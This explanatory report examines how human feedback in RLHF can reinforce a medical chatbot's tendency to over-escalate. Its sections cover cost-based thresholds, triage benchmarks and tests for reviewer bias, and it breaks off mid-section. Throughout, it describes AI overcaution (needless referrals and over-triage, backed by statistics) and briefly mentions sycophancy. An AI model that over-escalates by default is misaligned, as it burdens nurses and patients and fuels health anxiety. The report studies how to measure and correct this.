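# Human Feedback That Confirms a Model's Bias Instead of Correcting It: The Case of Over-Escalation

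## Background: how human feedback trains a model and how a shared bias gets through

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments. People mark the better of a model's answers, and training makes similar answers more frequent. Developers use RLHF to remove faults that are hard to write down as rules, which works as long as the people judging recognize those faults.

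For example, a medical chatbot might send too many patients with mild complaints to emergency care. Its developer asks clinicians to compare pairs of its answers, including two for a man who has had a cold for two days. One answer advises rest and fluids, and the other advises going to the emergency department. Most of the clinicians prefer the second because a missed emergency can kill a patient, while an unnecessary trip wastes an afternoon. After training on these comparisons, the chatbot sends even more people with colds to the emergency department.

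That example is invented, but tests of real chatbots show a milder bias in the same direction. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 22 ChatGPT models 45 descriptions of symptoms that real people had posted online, ten times each. The models had to choose between emergency care, an ordinary doctor's visit and self-care, and two physicians had decided the correct answers beforehand. All 22 models tended towards higher urgency. GPT-5.2 in its reasoning setting made 217 errors, and in 216 of them it recommended care that was too urgent. The same was true of 96 of o4-mini-high's 140 errors. Seventy per cent of all errors were on cases where self-care was correct. Only two of the 45 cases were emergencies, so the results give little evidence about how often the models recommend care that is not urgent enough.

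Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, found that among cases with a single correct level of urgency, OpenAI's consumer health tool rated 64.8% of the nonurgent ones too high. It mostly suggested a scheduled appointment for these cases and sent none of them to an emergency department. It also rated 51.6% of the emergencies too low. Those emergencies came from two conditions, an asthma attack and a complication of diabetes, and the tool missed none in a further test on four textbook emergencies such as stroke. Still, a developer who lowered every rating by one level would correct the overrating of nonurgent cases but make the underrating of emergencies worse.

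Over-escalation also does harm. Kopka and colleagues point to crowded emergency departments, avoidable costs, and users who come to believe that any minor symptom needs a doctor. According to *Position: The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025), overcautious health answers can particularly hurt people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder.

### From judgments to a trained model

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. For any question, that model has some probability of giving each possible answer, and this distribution before training on feedback is the *base policy*. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the rest of the process into three steps.

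The developer first collects judgments from *reviewers*, the people whose judgments of a model's outputs go into its training. Usually a reviewer sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, which is called a *preference comparison*. Some interfaces let reviewers mark how strongly they prefer an answer, but developers commonly reduce the mark to a plain choice before training, according to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF. A clinician who finds the urgent answer only slightly safer then influences training as much as one who is sure it is safer.

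Next the developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to score answers as the reviewers would. Each score is a single number that matters only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same question. Because the reward model works from features of the text, if reviewers keep choosing answers that mention the emergency department, mentioning it will tend to earn a higher score, even on questions no reviewer saw. The *reward gap* is the average score of answers that show a bias minus the average score of answers that do not.

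In the last step, the original model writes answers to new questions, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the model towards high-scoring answers. A penalty keeps it close to the base policy, because otherwise it can drift into odd text that scores well for the wrong reasons. *Optimisation strength* is how hard training pushes towards high scores relative to the penalty.

The trained model is therefore a compromise between what it did before and what the reward model scores highly. Training leaves a bias in the base policy roughly unchanged if the scores neither reward nor penalise it. If the scores favour the bias, it grows by an amount that depends on the reward gap and the optimisation strength. *Performance and safety of a fine-tuned small language model*, a study of emergency triage for children, fits this pattern. A model trained with a safety-oriented reward made fewer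 of certain dangerous underestimates than the comparison system and overestimated urgency in more children, but it recognised only 38.2% of the children in the most urgent group. The bias came from the design of the reward, so the result is evidence about how a biased reward affects a model, not about whether human reviewers would introduce that bias.

Training on corrections does not use a reward model. A *correction* is a reviewer's replacement for the model's answer, and the model learns to imitate it directly. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work that treats both comparisons and corrections as choices from a set of options. In a comparison, the reviewer usually chooses between two answers, both written by the model. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer need not be right, only better than the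 other one. If the chatbot offers "emergency department" and "doctor tomorrow" for a cold, the reviewer cannot choose "stay at home", but could write it as a correction.

Corrections take more effort than comparisons, since judging an answer is easier than composing one. A model trained on corrections learns to imitate the reviewers' own answers, so it moves towards their level of caution. That can still be an improvement if the model started out more cautious than they are. With comparisons, reviewers who even slightly favour the more urgent answer make the model's answers more urgent, however urgent they were to begin with.

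### Noise, bias and the direction of feedback

RLHF tolerates many reviewer mistakes. These can be *noise*, which has no consistent direction, or *bias*, which does. Suppose that home care is right for a cold. Reviewers who err at random in three comparisons out of ten still choose home care in the other seven, so the reward model scores it higher. If reviewers instead choose the emergency department six times out of ten, the reward model learns to score that higher, and ten thousand more comparisons from the same people only make it more confident in the wrong ranking.

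*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that reviewers whose condition affects their judgment can pass a shared bias on to the model. Neural networks often cope with a good deal of random mislabelling, but standard training does not remove errors that lean in one direction, and reviewers who work under the same conditions can all err in the same way. A developer who checks data by how often reviewers agree will catch random errors, but may mistake agreement caused by a shared bias for a sign of good work.

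A *shared bias* is a systematic error that a model and its reviewers make in the same direction. Identifying the error requires an *outside standard*, which is a measure of the right answer that does not depend on the reviewers' opinion, such as what later happened to the patients or an explicit rule about how serious each kind of mistake is. Feedback is *corrective* if it moves the model towards the outside standard, and *confirming* if it leaves the model in place or moves it further away. Both terms describe the feedback's effect, regardless of the reviewer's intent. For example, a reviewer who picks "doctor tomorrow" over "emergency department" for a cold gives corrective feedback, even though the chosen answer is also wrong.

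The best-studied related problem is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated or implied view even when that view is wrong. Reviewers also like agreement, so their choices can reward it. Casper and colleagues report that RLHF has not eliminated sycophancy and amplifies it in some cases, though they consider it unclear how much of it RLHF causes. This is evidence about urgency only by analogy, because a sycophantic model adapts to each user, while the chatbot in the example leans the same way for everyone. The two cases share a mechanism, in which reviewers' preferences pass through their scores into the model. There is little direct evidence that reviewers' preferences have made a model too quick to escalate.

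### What counts as over-escalation

*Over-escalation* is choosing a more drastic response than the situation warrants. The term covers actions that differ in who suffers the consequences and in what a cautious person would do.

In medicine, escalation mostly means raising a case's urgency level. *Over-triage* is rating a case as more urgent than it is, and *under-triage* is rating it as less urgent. The firmest measurements of over-escalation come from triage because urgency levels form a scale, so researchers can count errors in each direction.

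Over-escalation can also mean handing a case to a human unnecessarily. A customer-service chatbot that passes every routine refund to staff over-escalates even if it treats none of them as urgent. This adds to the staff's work and delays customers with harder problems. In a medical chatbot, both meanings often apply, since "see a doctor" both raises the urgency and passes the decision to a human.

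In a conflict, over-escalation means making a more hostile move than the situation calls for, as when a model in a simulated crisis recommends an attack where a diplomatic protest would be enough. A reviewer cautious enough to favour the emergency department for a cold may well reject an air strike for the same reason. If reviewers and the model share a bias towards hostile moves, it must therefore come from something other than caution, perhaps a professional culture that values firmness or a belief that restraint invites attack. Findings about cautious clinicians do not apply to military advice without separate evidence about the people who review it.

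### How a model and its reviewers come to lean alike

A language model and its reviewers draw on the same culture. The model first learns from text that people wrote, and that text has gaps. Kopka and colleagues cite an earlier suggestion that models seldom recommend self-care because people seldom discuss it online. They also consider that safety measures may have made models less likely to recommend it, and that newer models may give more self-care advice because they reason before answering. Their study did not test any of these explanations.

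Professional habit can also give reviewers a shared bias. Clinicians commonly treat under-triage as the more serious error, and both triage studies accept that it usually is. This habit is reasonable when judging one patient at a time, but applying it to every comparison in a training set consistently pushes the model toward escalation. Reviewers' preferences also depend on context. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people may prefer a cautious answer in a safety-critical field and dislike the same caution in casual conversation.

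Written instructions can bias reviewers who had no bias before. Lambert describes buyers and sellers of preference data agreeing on long documents that set out priorities and corner cases. If such a document tells reviewers to choose the safer answer when in doubt, and never mentions the downsides of a needless referral, careful reviewers will all err in the same direction. Casper and colleagues knew of no public research on how the framing of instructions affects the results.

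Finally, reviewers normally see the model's answer before they judge it, and the answer can shift their judgment towards the model's. This is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. The reviewer's bias then comes partly from the model.

### From video games to the training of 2026

Researchers had trained software agents on human ratings for some years before Paul Christiano and colleagues gave the method its standard form in 2017. In their experiments, people compared short clips of an agent playing Atari games, a reward model learned from their choices, and the agent learned from the reward model. In 2022, OpenAI published InstructGPT, a language model trained with the same method to follow written instructions. Its training used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final stage. ChatGPT was trained with nearly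 the same procedure later that year.

In 2023, a survey by Casper and colleagues described reviewer error as a limit of RLHF. It gives reasons to doubt a common formal model of the method, in which each judgment reflects a person's true wishes plus random noise. OpenAI had selected InstructGPT's reviewers partly for their agreement with its own researchers, which narrowed the range of opinion before they judged any answers. Reviewers can also make correlated mistakes. In the survey's example, which resembles over-caution, people asked to pick text that meets certain constraints can come to prefer evasive or empty answers.

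Casper and colleagues call a problem tractable if better practice within RLHF could address it, and fundamental if fully solving it would require another method. They class evaluators' biased opinions and careless mistakes as tractable, but their inability to judge difficult tasks as fundamental. For the latter, they cite an experiment in which reviewers with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. Judging a stranger's symptoms from a few typed lines may involve both kinds of problem. If so, better instructions would remove only part of the error.

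RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists two methods used alongside it, imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes a newer pattern in which developers train several specialist models and then teach one general model to match their outputs. Not every laboratory does this, but where one does, a specialist that has picked up a bias from its reviewers could pass it on to the general model, whose developers may never look at the reviewers' original comparisons.

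AI models also do much of the judging. According to Lambert, a human preference judgment costs a dollar or more, while an AI judgment costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human data as high in noise and low in bias, and AI data as the reverse. But human data is not low in bias when the raters share the model's bias. Using an AI judge doesn't obviously solve this, since it too learned from human text and often from human preferences. Many developers now write *rubrics*, lists of criteria against which an AI judge scores each answer. A person's view of how much caution is right, written once into the rubric, then affects every answer the judge scores.

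In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), OpenAI credits more than 260 physicians with shaping, among other things, how urgently the product encourages people to see a clinician. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that by June 2026 physicians had reviewed over 700,000 example answers, and that their feedback had become rubrics and evaluation criteria. These criteria include whether an answer is "appropriately cautious", which could penalize too much caution as well as too little. The faults OpenAI names include sounding too confident and not encouraging someone directly enough to seek care, but not needless referral. Neither announcement gives a figure for how often the physicians found an answer too cautious.

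## Deciding how much escalation is right and measuring the model against it

Suppose a health service's chatbot either answers a patient's message itself or escalates it to a nurse. The developer picks out 1,000 messages where either choice could be sensible and finds that the chatbot escalates 400 of them. That number alone does not show whether it escalates too much. If reviewers approve of most of the 400 escalations, the chatbot may be right, or the reviewers may be as cautious as it is.

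Agreement among raters can hide a large error. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six language models conversations between triage nurses and patients and asked for an urgency level from 1 to 5. The models agreed with one another more than they agreed with the correct level, and their answers clustered in levels 2 and 3. On 50 of the conversations, three expert clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the correct level and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The best model scored 0.295. A developer who used one of these models to check another would have seen them agree on many wrong answers. This result applies directly to AI judges but only by analogy to human reviewers, since the clinicians in this study were accurate.

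The developer therefore needs an outside standard. One rule that works in many fields compares the burden of escalating with the harm of a mistake.

### A rule based on costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive such a rule for a model that can either act on its own answer or hand the case to a person. Handing over always costs the same amount, the person's time. Acting costs nothing if the answer is right, and more than the person's time if it is wrong. If p is the chance that the model's answer is right, acting costs (1 − p) × the cost of an error on average. Escalating is cheaper when

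cost of escalating < (1 − p) × cost of an error.

Dividing both sides by the cost of an error and rearranging gives the rule. The model should escalate when

p < 1 − (cost of escalating ÷ cost of an error).

The threshold depends only on how bad an error is relative to an escalation. If an error is four times as bad, the chatbot should reply when its chance of answering correctly is above 1 − 1/4, or 75%. At a 90% chance, replying has an expected loss equivalent to 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 nurse reviews, compared with 1 for escalating, so the chatbot should reply. At a 60% chance, the expected loss from replying rises to 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 reviews, so it should escalate.

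DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that this threshold minimizes expected cost if the model estimates p accurately. They also prove that a constant error in those estimates shifts the effective threshold by the same amount. A chatbot that underestimates p by ten percentage points escalates every message with a true p below 85%. For messages between 75% and 85%, it uses one nurse review when replying would have had an expected cost of only 0.6 to 1 review. A chatbot that overestimates p by ten points replies to messages with a true p as low as 65%, at an expected cost of up to 1.4 reviews, compared with 1 for escalating.

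The rule treats the human's answer as correct, every error as equally bad and every escalation as equally burdensome. The last assumption fails when a nurse has a long queue, because each extra message delays the others. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that the real harms and burdens may be uncertain or depend on the context.

Raising a patient's urgency level calls for a slightly different rule. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) counts a cost for sending a patient to the emergency department only when the visit turns out to be needless. If q is the chance of an emergency, the average cost of sending the patient is (1 − q) × the cost of a needless visit, and the average cost of not sending them is q × the cost of a missed emergency. Sending has the lower average cost when q exceeds the cost of a needless visit divided by the sum of the two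 costs. If a missed emergency costs 4 times as much as a needless visit, that threshold is 1/5, or 20%. Under the first rule, at the same ratio, a chatbot about to tell a patient to stay at home would escalate once the chance of being wrong passed 25%. The first rule's threshold is higher because it counts the nurse's time as a cost even when the nurse finds a real emergency. The developer has to choose the rule that fits the action before counting errors, because the two rules give different results for borderline patients, those with a 20–25% chance of an emergency.

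### The running example: 400 escalations where the rule calls for 150

In the chatbot example, escalating uses a nurse's time, so the first rule applies. The service decides that a wrong reply is four times as bad as a nurse review, which sets the threshold at 75%.

The developer now needs to know how often the chatbot's replies are right, including replies to messages it would normally pass on. So the chatbot drafts a reply to each of the 1,000 messages without sending any, while nurses handle the messages as usual. The developer later compares the drafts with what happened to the patients, sorts similar messages into groups, and works out the share of correct drafts in each group. The groups where fewer than 75% of drafts are correct contain 150 messages, so the chatbot should have escalated those 150, but it escalated 400. All these numbers are invented. Feedback on this chatbot is corrective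 if training on it moves the number of escalations from 400 towards 150, and confirming if the number stays at 400 or rises.

The two totals do not show which messages the chatbot got wrong. If the 400 include all 150 that needed a nurse, the chatbot made 250 needless escalations. If they include only 120, it made 280 and missed 30 messages that needed a nurse. The developer has to compare the lists message by message.

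The same data can be used to estimate how many nurse reviews over-escalation wastes. Suppose the chatbot escalated all 150 messages that needed it, plus 250 others for which its drafts were right 90% of the time. Replying to those 250 would have led to an average loss equivalent to 0.4 reviews per message, while escalating uses one review per message. Over-escalation then wastes the equivalent of 250 × 0.6 = 150 nurse reviews for every 1,000 borderline messages.

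### The thresholds that models apply

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the thresholds of eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. The models had to predict whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. Each case came with a hint with the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for cases of that kind, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a high credit score. The model first made its prediction, then saw that prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate.

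The researchers varied the accuracy stated in the hint to see how high it had to be before a model acted. They fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and took the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% as its *implicit threshold*. Under the cost rule, each threshold would be correct at a cost ratio of 1 ÷ (1 − threshold).

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio at which it would be correct |
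|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

At a cost ratio of 4, where the right threshold is 75%, two of these models escalate too little and six too much. For the last two, the fitted line stays above 50% even at perfect accuracy, so no cost ratio would justify their behaviour. Neither size nor family predicted the threshold. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini come from the same developer, but their thresholds differ by 38 points. A developer therefore has to measure a model's threshold rather than guess it. Stronger models have since replaced most of these eight, so the individual figures matter less than their spread.

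A model can over-escalate either because its threshold is high or because it underestimates its own accuracy. To separate the two causes, the researchers removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalation rate. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%), which by itself leads to too few escalations. Mixtral 8x7B's estimate was 97%, while the models' actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%, but it still escalated most of the time because its threshold was so high. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80% against an actual 78%. A developer who checked only that average would miss that the model underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 on toxic comments.

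When the researchers scored individual decisions against the rule at a cost ratio of 4, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly 62% of the time and GPT-5-mini 65%. Stating the cost ratio in the prompt and allowing more reasoning raised these figures to 79% and 87%. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked applications of the rule raised its score further.

The standard in these experiments depends partly on human opinion. For hotel bookings, the correct answer is whether the guest cancelled, but for loans it is what the lender decided, and for comments it is what the raters decided. A model that shared the lenders' prejudices would count as accurate and would have little reason to escalate.

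### Over-escalation in medical triage

The broadest recent test of chatbots on triage is *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), which covers mental health. The researchers wrote 112 cases with the help of a language model, and a psychiatrist checked them all. There were 28 cases at each of four levels: routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and immediate assessment. Each of the 15 chatbots received each case as one long message from the patient or a relative. Of 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent. The other 23 recommended assessment within 24 to 48 hours for emergencies, so the chatbots underrated 5.5% of the 415 emergencies.

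This test had the same number of cases at each urgency level, whereas the test by Kopka and colleagues included very few emergencies. The chatbots therefore had as many chances to underrate urgency as to overrate it. They did worst on cases that needed an assessment within a week, and rated 80% of those as more urgent than they were.

Much of this over-triage seems to come from where the chatbots set the thresholds between levels. They ranked the cases by urgency in much the same order, and differed mainly in how urgent a case had to be before they moved it up a level. Weilnhammer and colleagues fitted a relabelling rule for each chatbot, which might change its "within a week" to "routine", and then applied the rules to rewritten messages about the same cases. Average accuracy rose from 51% to 68%, and no chatbot caught fewer emergencies, so part of the over-triage added no safety on these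 cases. The researchers did not test the rules on new cases, where a lower rating might miss an emergency.

They also had 50 clinicians rate the cases. On cases where at least three quarters of the clinicians agreed, the chatbots' over-triage rate was 36.1% measured against the preset labels but only 23.1% measured against the clinicians' labels. Where clinicians disagreed with the preset labels, they mostly chose a more urgent level. Either the preset labels were too low or the clinicians also over-triaged, and we can't tell which without data on what happens to such patients. If these clinicians reviewed the chatbots' answers, they would approve a good part of what the preset labels count as over-triage.

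A developer would also have learned little from simple agreement rates. Two clinicians rating the same case agreed 63.1% of the time, and a clinician and a chatbot agreed 58.2% of the time. By that measure, the chatbots seem to do almost as well as another clinician, even though their errors are overwhelmingly in one direction.

A standard can also hide over-escalation by counting it as correct. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) compared two triage tools with the urgency levels recorded for 10,030 emergency-department cases. The better tool matched the recorded level in 57.5% of cases. The paper also reports an "acceptable" accuracy of 86.1% for that tool, which counts a rating one level too urgent as correct. The tool over-triaged 29.5% of cases, but the lenient measure counted less than one percentage point of that as error. A developer who looked only at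 the lenient measure would not notice a bias towards the next level up, and would have no reason to correct it.

Written protocols offer a stricter standard. Nurses who triage by telephone follow guidelines that list questions in order of urgency, and the first "yes" determines what the caller should do. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, tested GPT-5.2 on 566 invented cases whose correct answers came from such guidelines. Asked directly, the model over-triaged 44% of them. When it only had to pick the guideline and answer its questions, and a fixed rule turned the answers into a recommendation, over-triage fell to 2%. The model could evidently read the notes but erred when it chose the level of care itself. The comparison favours the guideline method, because the guidelines' publisher wrote the cases to test particular guideline questions. Five expert nurses answered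 correctly 94.4% of the time on a subset of 50 cases, which suggests that trained people can keep to a written standard. The standard still reflects its writers' view of how much caution is right.

### The Escalation Bias Index

A single number for the direction of a model's errors would make models easier to compare. Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026), in *IyawoBench v2.0*, propose one, based on 200 invented cases of fever that they modelled on patient records from 19 Nigerian primary health centres. For each case a model must choose between treating the patient at the centre, referring them the same day and referring them immediately. The *Escalation Bias Index* is

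share of emergencies referred at all − share of mild cases kept at the centre.

A model that refers everyone immediately scores 1 − 0 = 1, and a model with no errors scores 0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 referred every emergency but also 47.5% of the mild cases, for an index of 0.475. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.225 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.05. Gabriel and Olawuyi set the cut-off for a formal finding of bias at 0.65. Claude's score is below that, although they list it as biased in their summary.

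The index has serious gaps. Llama 3.1 8B has a nearly balanced score of 0.05, but it gave 77 of the 100 emergencies a same-day referral when they needed an immediate one. The index misses these errors because it counts any referral as a success. If only immediate referrals counted, the model's score would be 0.23 − 0.95 = −0.72, a strong bias towards too little urgency. The index also leaves out the middle level, where Claude raised 51 of 60 same-day cases to immediate referral.

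Subtracting one rate from the other can also give a better score to a chatbot that makes more errors of both kinds. In the running example, suppose one chatbot escalates all 150 messages that need a nurse and 250 of the 850 that do not. It keeps the other 600, so its index is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. A second chatbot escalates only 120 of the 150 and needlessly escalates 280 of the 850. It keeps the other 570, so its index is 0.80 − 0.67 = 0.13, which is the better score. A developer should record the two rates separately and use the index only as a quick sign of direction.

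### Tests in which chatbots underrate emergencies

ChatGPT Health rated about half of the emergencies in the test described earlier as less urgent than they were, so not every health chatbot errs mainly toward urgency. Ramaswamy and colleagues traced 28 of the 33 errors to an asthma attack. The tool's explanations mentioned a warning sign in the patient's blood gases but dismissed it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In ambiguous cases, where physicians accepted either the emergency department or a doctor's visit within two days, the tool also favored the less urgent option, choosing the doctor's visit 72.7% of the time.

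The size of this effect depends on how the researchers ask the question. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the original 60 cases to six other models. With the original prompt, which demands one of four letters, 17% of the models' answers on the emergency cases underrated the urgency. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words, the rate was 50% if the models could answer freely and 21% if they had to answer with a single letter. The free answers often told the patient to be seen that day and to go to the emergency department if a home test came back high, and the AI judges scored this as "within 24–48 hours". Scoring may not explain the whole difference, because the models may also have given different advice in each format. The researchers did not test ChatGPT Health itself.

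Yamin and colleagues reanalysed the same cases to study the threshold at which each model recommends emergency care. They asked each model for the probability of an emergency in one query and for a recommendation in another, then estimated the relative weights on missed emergencies and needless visits that best explained its recommendations. All the models they tested were good at ranking emergencies above other cases, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran ChatGPT Health. ChatGPT Health had caught about 48% of emergencies while sending about 10% of other patients to the emergency department. The other models caught 94–100%, with needless referrals between 12% and 28%. Telling GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless visit raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals. A badly placed threshold therefore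 explains much of the failure, but not all of it, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's own probability estimates would have allowed at the same rate of needless referrals.

Other tests had similar results for some models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 underrated 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%, while over-triage across all cases was only 5–7%. In the study by Heerschap and colleagues, the better tool rated 67% of the most urgent patients too low, almost always by one level.

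These results are consistent with the evidence of over-escalation, because one model can err in both directions. ChatGPT Health recommended a doctor for some cases that could have been managed at home and for others that needed the emergency department. A developer therefore has to measure the model's threshold for recommending a doctor separately from its threshold for recommending the emergency department.

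### Who sets the cost, and when caution is not a bias

The conclusion about the running example depends on the ratio of 4 between the harm of a wrong reply and the harm of a wasted nurse review. Suppose the 400 messages that the chatbot escalates are exactly those where its reply has less than a 90% chance of being right. At a ratio of 10, the threshold is 90%, and all 400 escalations are correct. A reviewer who defends them may be biased, or may believe that the ratio should be 10.

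Yamin and colleagues argue that there is "no universally correct utility function" for such choices. A crowded city hospital, a remote clinic and a parent worried about a child at midnight can reasonably weigh the two errors differently. Hospital protocols for stroke and sepsis deliberately accept many false alarms. The researchers object to leaving the ratio of these weights unstated. When they gave models no instructions about how to weigh the errors, the ratios they inferred varied widely between models, and even between reasoning settings of the same model. When nobody has stated a ratio, they recommend that the system ask for one or apply a safety-first default that it states openly.

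The weights assigned to different errors can reverse a ranking of models. Gabriel and Olawuyi scored their three models and several trivial strategies under different tables of weights. When missed emergencies were weighted very heavily and referrals lightly, referring everyone immediately scored best. When needless referrals were weighted heavily, Llama 3.1 8B scored best, although it delayed 77 of 100 emergencies. They also report that Llama 3.3 70B narrowly beat Claude under a balanced table, but the weights and error counts they print put Claude ahead. They describe the weights as illustrative, but a hospital administrator who picked the second table would be choosing a model that most emergency physicians would refuse to use.

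Experts also disagree about individual cases. A physician who reviewed answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not accept that the asthma patient clearly belonged in the emergency department. On 15 disputed answers, the physician's own choice fell within the benchmark's accepted range only six times. One physician and 15 hand-picked answers prove little about the benchmark as a whole, but they do show that doctors' labels are themselves judgments. Later outcomes are therefore a better standard where they exist.

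Some escalation that looks excessive is a sensible response to missing information. In the free-text test by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 60% of answers made the advice depend on something the patient had yet to check or report. Scoring such an answer by its most urgent branch would make the model look too cautious, and scoring it by its mildest would make it look careless. Escalation can also be right because the decision shouldn't be left to a model. Few people would call it a bias when a model declines to decide whom a self-driving car should save. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave six of their models dilemmas of this kind, and the models handed over between 68% and 100% of the decisions.

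A chatbot that consistently applies a cost ratio of 10 escalates nearly every message it has less than a 90% chance of answering well, and few of the others. If it instead escalates messages it would almost certainly answer well while replying to doubtful ones, no cost ratio explains its choices. The developer can check this with the message-by-message comparison, without first settling on the right ratio. This requires a record of how often the model's own choice would have turned out well, which a health service can collect but nobody has for a simulated war.

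The ratio should be fixed before anyone counts the chatbot's escalations, because people who have seen the count can pick a ratio that makes it look acceptable. Wrong replies harm patients, while needless reviews take up nurses' time and delay other patients, so patients and nurses should both have a say in setting the ratio. The reviewers should not set it alone, since it is meant to test their judgment as well as the model's. The developer can then repeat the count at several ratios. If the chatbot still escalates too much at the highest ratio that anyone involved would defend, the finding of over-escalation does not depend on whose ratio the service adopts.

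## Testing whether the reviewers share the model's bias

In the running example, the chatbot escalates 400 borderline messages where the cost rule calls for 150. The developer plans to hire nurses to correct it, but nurses who escalate as readily as the chatbot would not reduce the over-escalation. The developer can check whether the nurses share this bias before collecting any training data, because the earlier measurement provides 1,000 messages whose right answers do not depend on the nurses' opinion.

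### The reviewer test

The developer picks 200 of the messages. For 100 of them, the rule is to send the chatbot's draft reply, because at least 75% of the drafts for messages of that kind are correct. The other 100 need a nurse. Each reviewer reads the message and the draft, then decides whether to send the draft or escalate. The reviewers work alone and do not see what the chatbot chose, since its choice could influence theirs. They are told to count a wrong reply as four times as bad as a nurse review, which is the agreed ratio. Otherwise a reviewer who thinks a wrong reply is ten times as bad would appear to be making mistakes.

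The developer should take the right answers from the rule, not from how each case turned out. Suppose the rule requires escalating every message about a certain rash, and 60% of the drafts for these messages are correct and would have done the patient no harm. If the developer scored reviewers by outcomes alone, a reviewer who followed the rule perfectly would seem to escalate needlessly 60% of the time.

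Here are invented results for three groups of reviewers. For the chatbot's row, I assumed that it escalates every message that needs a nurse and 250 of the 850 that don't.

| | Needless escalations per 100 messages the chatbot should answer | Missed escalations per 100 messages that need a nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 29 | 0 |
| Emergency nurses | 62 | 1 |
| Practice nurses | 38 | 4 |
| Telephone-triage nurses | 12 | 9 |

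The effect on training depends on the kind of feedback. Corrections pull the chatbot towards its reviewers' own rate of needless escalation, so corrections from the emergency nurses or the practice nurses would raise its rate above 29. Preference comparisons reduce escalation if reviewers choose to send the draft more than 50% of the time. The practice nurses send it 62 times out of 100, so their comparisons should make the chatbot escalate less, even though they escalate more than it does. The emergency nurses' comparisons would make it escalate more. The telephone-triage nurses would reduce needless escalation with either kind of feedback, but their corrections would also teach the chatbot to miss some messages that need a nurse.

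This reasoning depends on the 100 messages being alike, and they may not be. A shared bias does the most damage when the reviewers and the model err on the same cases, so the developer should look separately at the 29 messages that the chatbot escalates needlessly. If the practice nurses would also escalate 26 of those 29, their comparisons would reinforce the chatbot's over-escalation while discouraging escalations it seldom makes. If they would escalate only 8 of the 29, their comparisons can correct the over-escalation.

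With 100 judgments, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, which is barely enough to distinguish a 60% preference for escalation from an even split. Detecting a 55% preference takes about 400 judgments. The real margins are wider, because judgments by the same reviewer or about the same message tend to be similar.

The developer then repeats the test, randomly assigning reviewers different instructions. Some might read "if in doubt, choose the safer answer", and others only the cost ratio. If needless escalations fall sharply under the second version, the wording caused much of the problem and changing it will fix that part easily. If they stay high under every version, the developer needs other reviewers or another kind of feedback.

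Reviewers' beliefs about the model can also affect their judgments. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which changing what people believed about an AI agent's abilities changed which examples of its behaviour they preferred. By analogy, a nurse who has heard that the chatbot is unreliable may escalate drafts that a better-informed nurse would send. The developer should either give all reviewers the same description of the chatbot or vary the description deliberately.

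Even experienced reviewers can miss most of the errors planted to test them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of AI systems that do science, describes a trial in which a medical journal's reviewers read a manuscript with eight deliberate weaknesses. The 221 reviewers found two on average, and 16% found none. That trial measured how much reviewers overlook, but the test for the chatbot also has to measure whether they err toward too much escalation or too little.

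### Why agreement among reviewers proves nothing

Developers commonly check reviewers by measuring how often they agree with each other, and settle disagreements by majority vote. Neither practice reveals a bias the reviewers share, and majority voting strengthens it.

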